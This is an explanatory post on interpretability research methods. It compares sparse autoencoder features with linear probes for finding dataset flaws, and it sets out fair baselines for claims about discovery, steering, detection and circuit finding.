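In a small test on one of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single SAE feature distinguished texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation, which led them to discover a flaw in the dataset that nobody had labelled. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space.

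They then found that an ordinary probe could have led them to the same pattern. They trained a logistic regression on the same dataset, using only its existing labels (human or ChatGPT), and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The tokens with the highest output were mostly punctuation, which the dataset had no label for.

A second dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, gave a similar result. Both an SAE feature and logistic regression revealed sentences such as "He will can go" that were wrongly labelled as grammatical. But the SAE feature matched the majority view of three language models more often than logistic regression did on examples where that majority disagreed with the official label. Its accuracy over all the examples was about the same, so it must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

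In both cases the researchers tried the ordinary probe after they had learned from the SAE what to look for, which makes the probe's success less impressive. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a probe yields one direction, while an SAE can split the same difference into many features and rank them. Neuronpedia already describes many of those features, which saves work. SAEs may therefore be more convenient for exploring data, even where a simpler method could find the same thing.

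A fair test of discovery would compare SAEs with other methods that need no labels for the concept. Researchers could group texts by similarity, or give a language model samples from both sets and ask how they differ. Each method would propose the same number of concepts, and people who didn't know which method had proposed each concept would check whether it held on new data. The comparison should include SAEs with random parts, because they score nearly as well as trained ones on several standard measures. Some fields allow a stricter test. For example, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that extracted new chess concepts from a model and found that human players could learn them.

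### Matching the baseline to the claim

Orgad and colleagues' checklist for useful interpretability research includes beating prompting and fine-tuning, which is the right standard for a claim about control. Prompting should be the first baseline, because it did best in AxBench and needs no access to the model's weights. The comparison should use the same concepts and judge for each method, and report whether the model still follows instructions, since strong steering damages that ability. Users can override prompting with jailbreaks, so a researcher who claims that steering is harder to override should test both under hostile prompts, with fine-tuning as a further baseline.

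A researcher who claims that a new method is better at detection should compare it with a linear probe on the raw activations. The probe should get the same tokens and labelled examples as the new method, and the researcher should try as many settings for it. Simple word counts are also worth testing, because if they score well, the dataset is too easy to show much about the model. If the new method needs no labels, a probe's higher score doesn't refute it, but the researcher should say how many labelled examples the probe needs to overtake it. In AxBench, 144 cheap labelled examples were enough for the probe to do so.

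Papers that claim to find a better circuit usually use EAP-IG as the baseline, run on the same prompts with the same ablation. The circuits must have the same number of edges, and the compute each method uses also matters. Training a mask for 1,000 steps takes about 200 times as many forward and backward passes as running five-step EAP-IG on one batch of the same size. A fair comparison would let EAP-IG use as much compute as the mask, for example by averaging its scores over many more prompts. Plain EAP adds almost no compute and sometimes does better than EAP-IG, so a new method should have to beat both.
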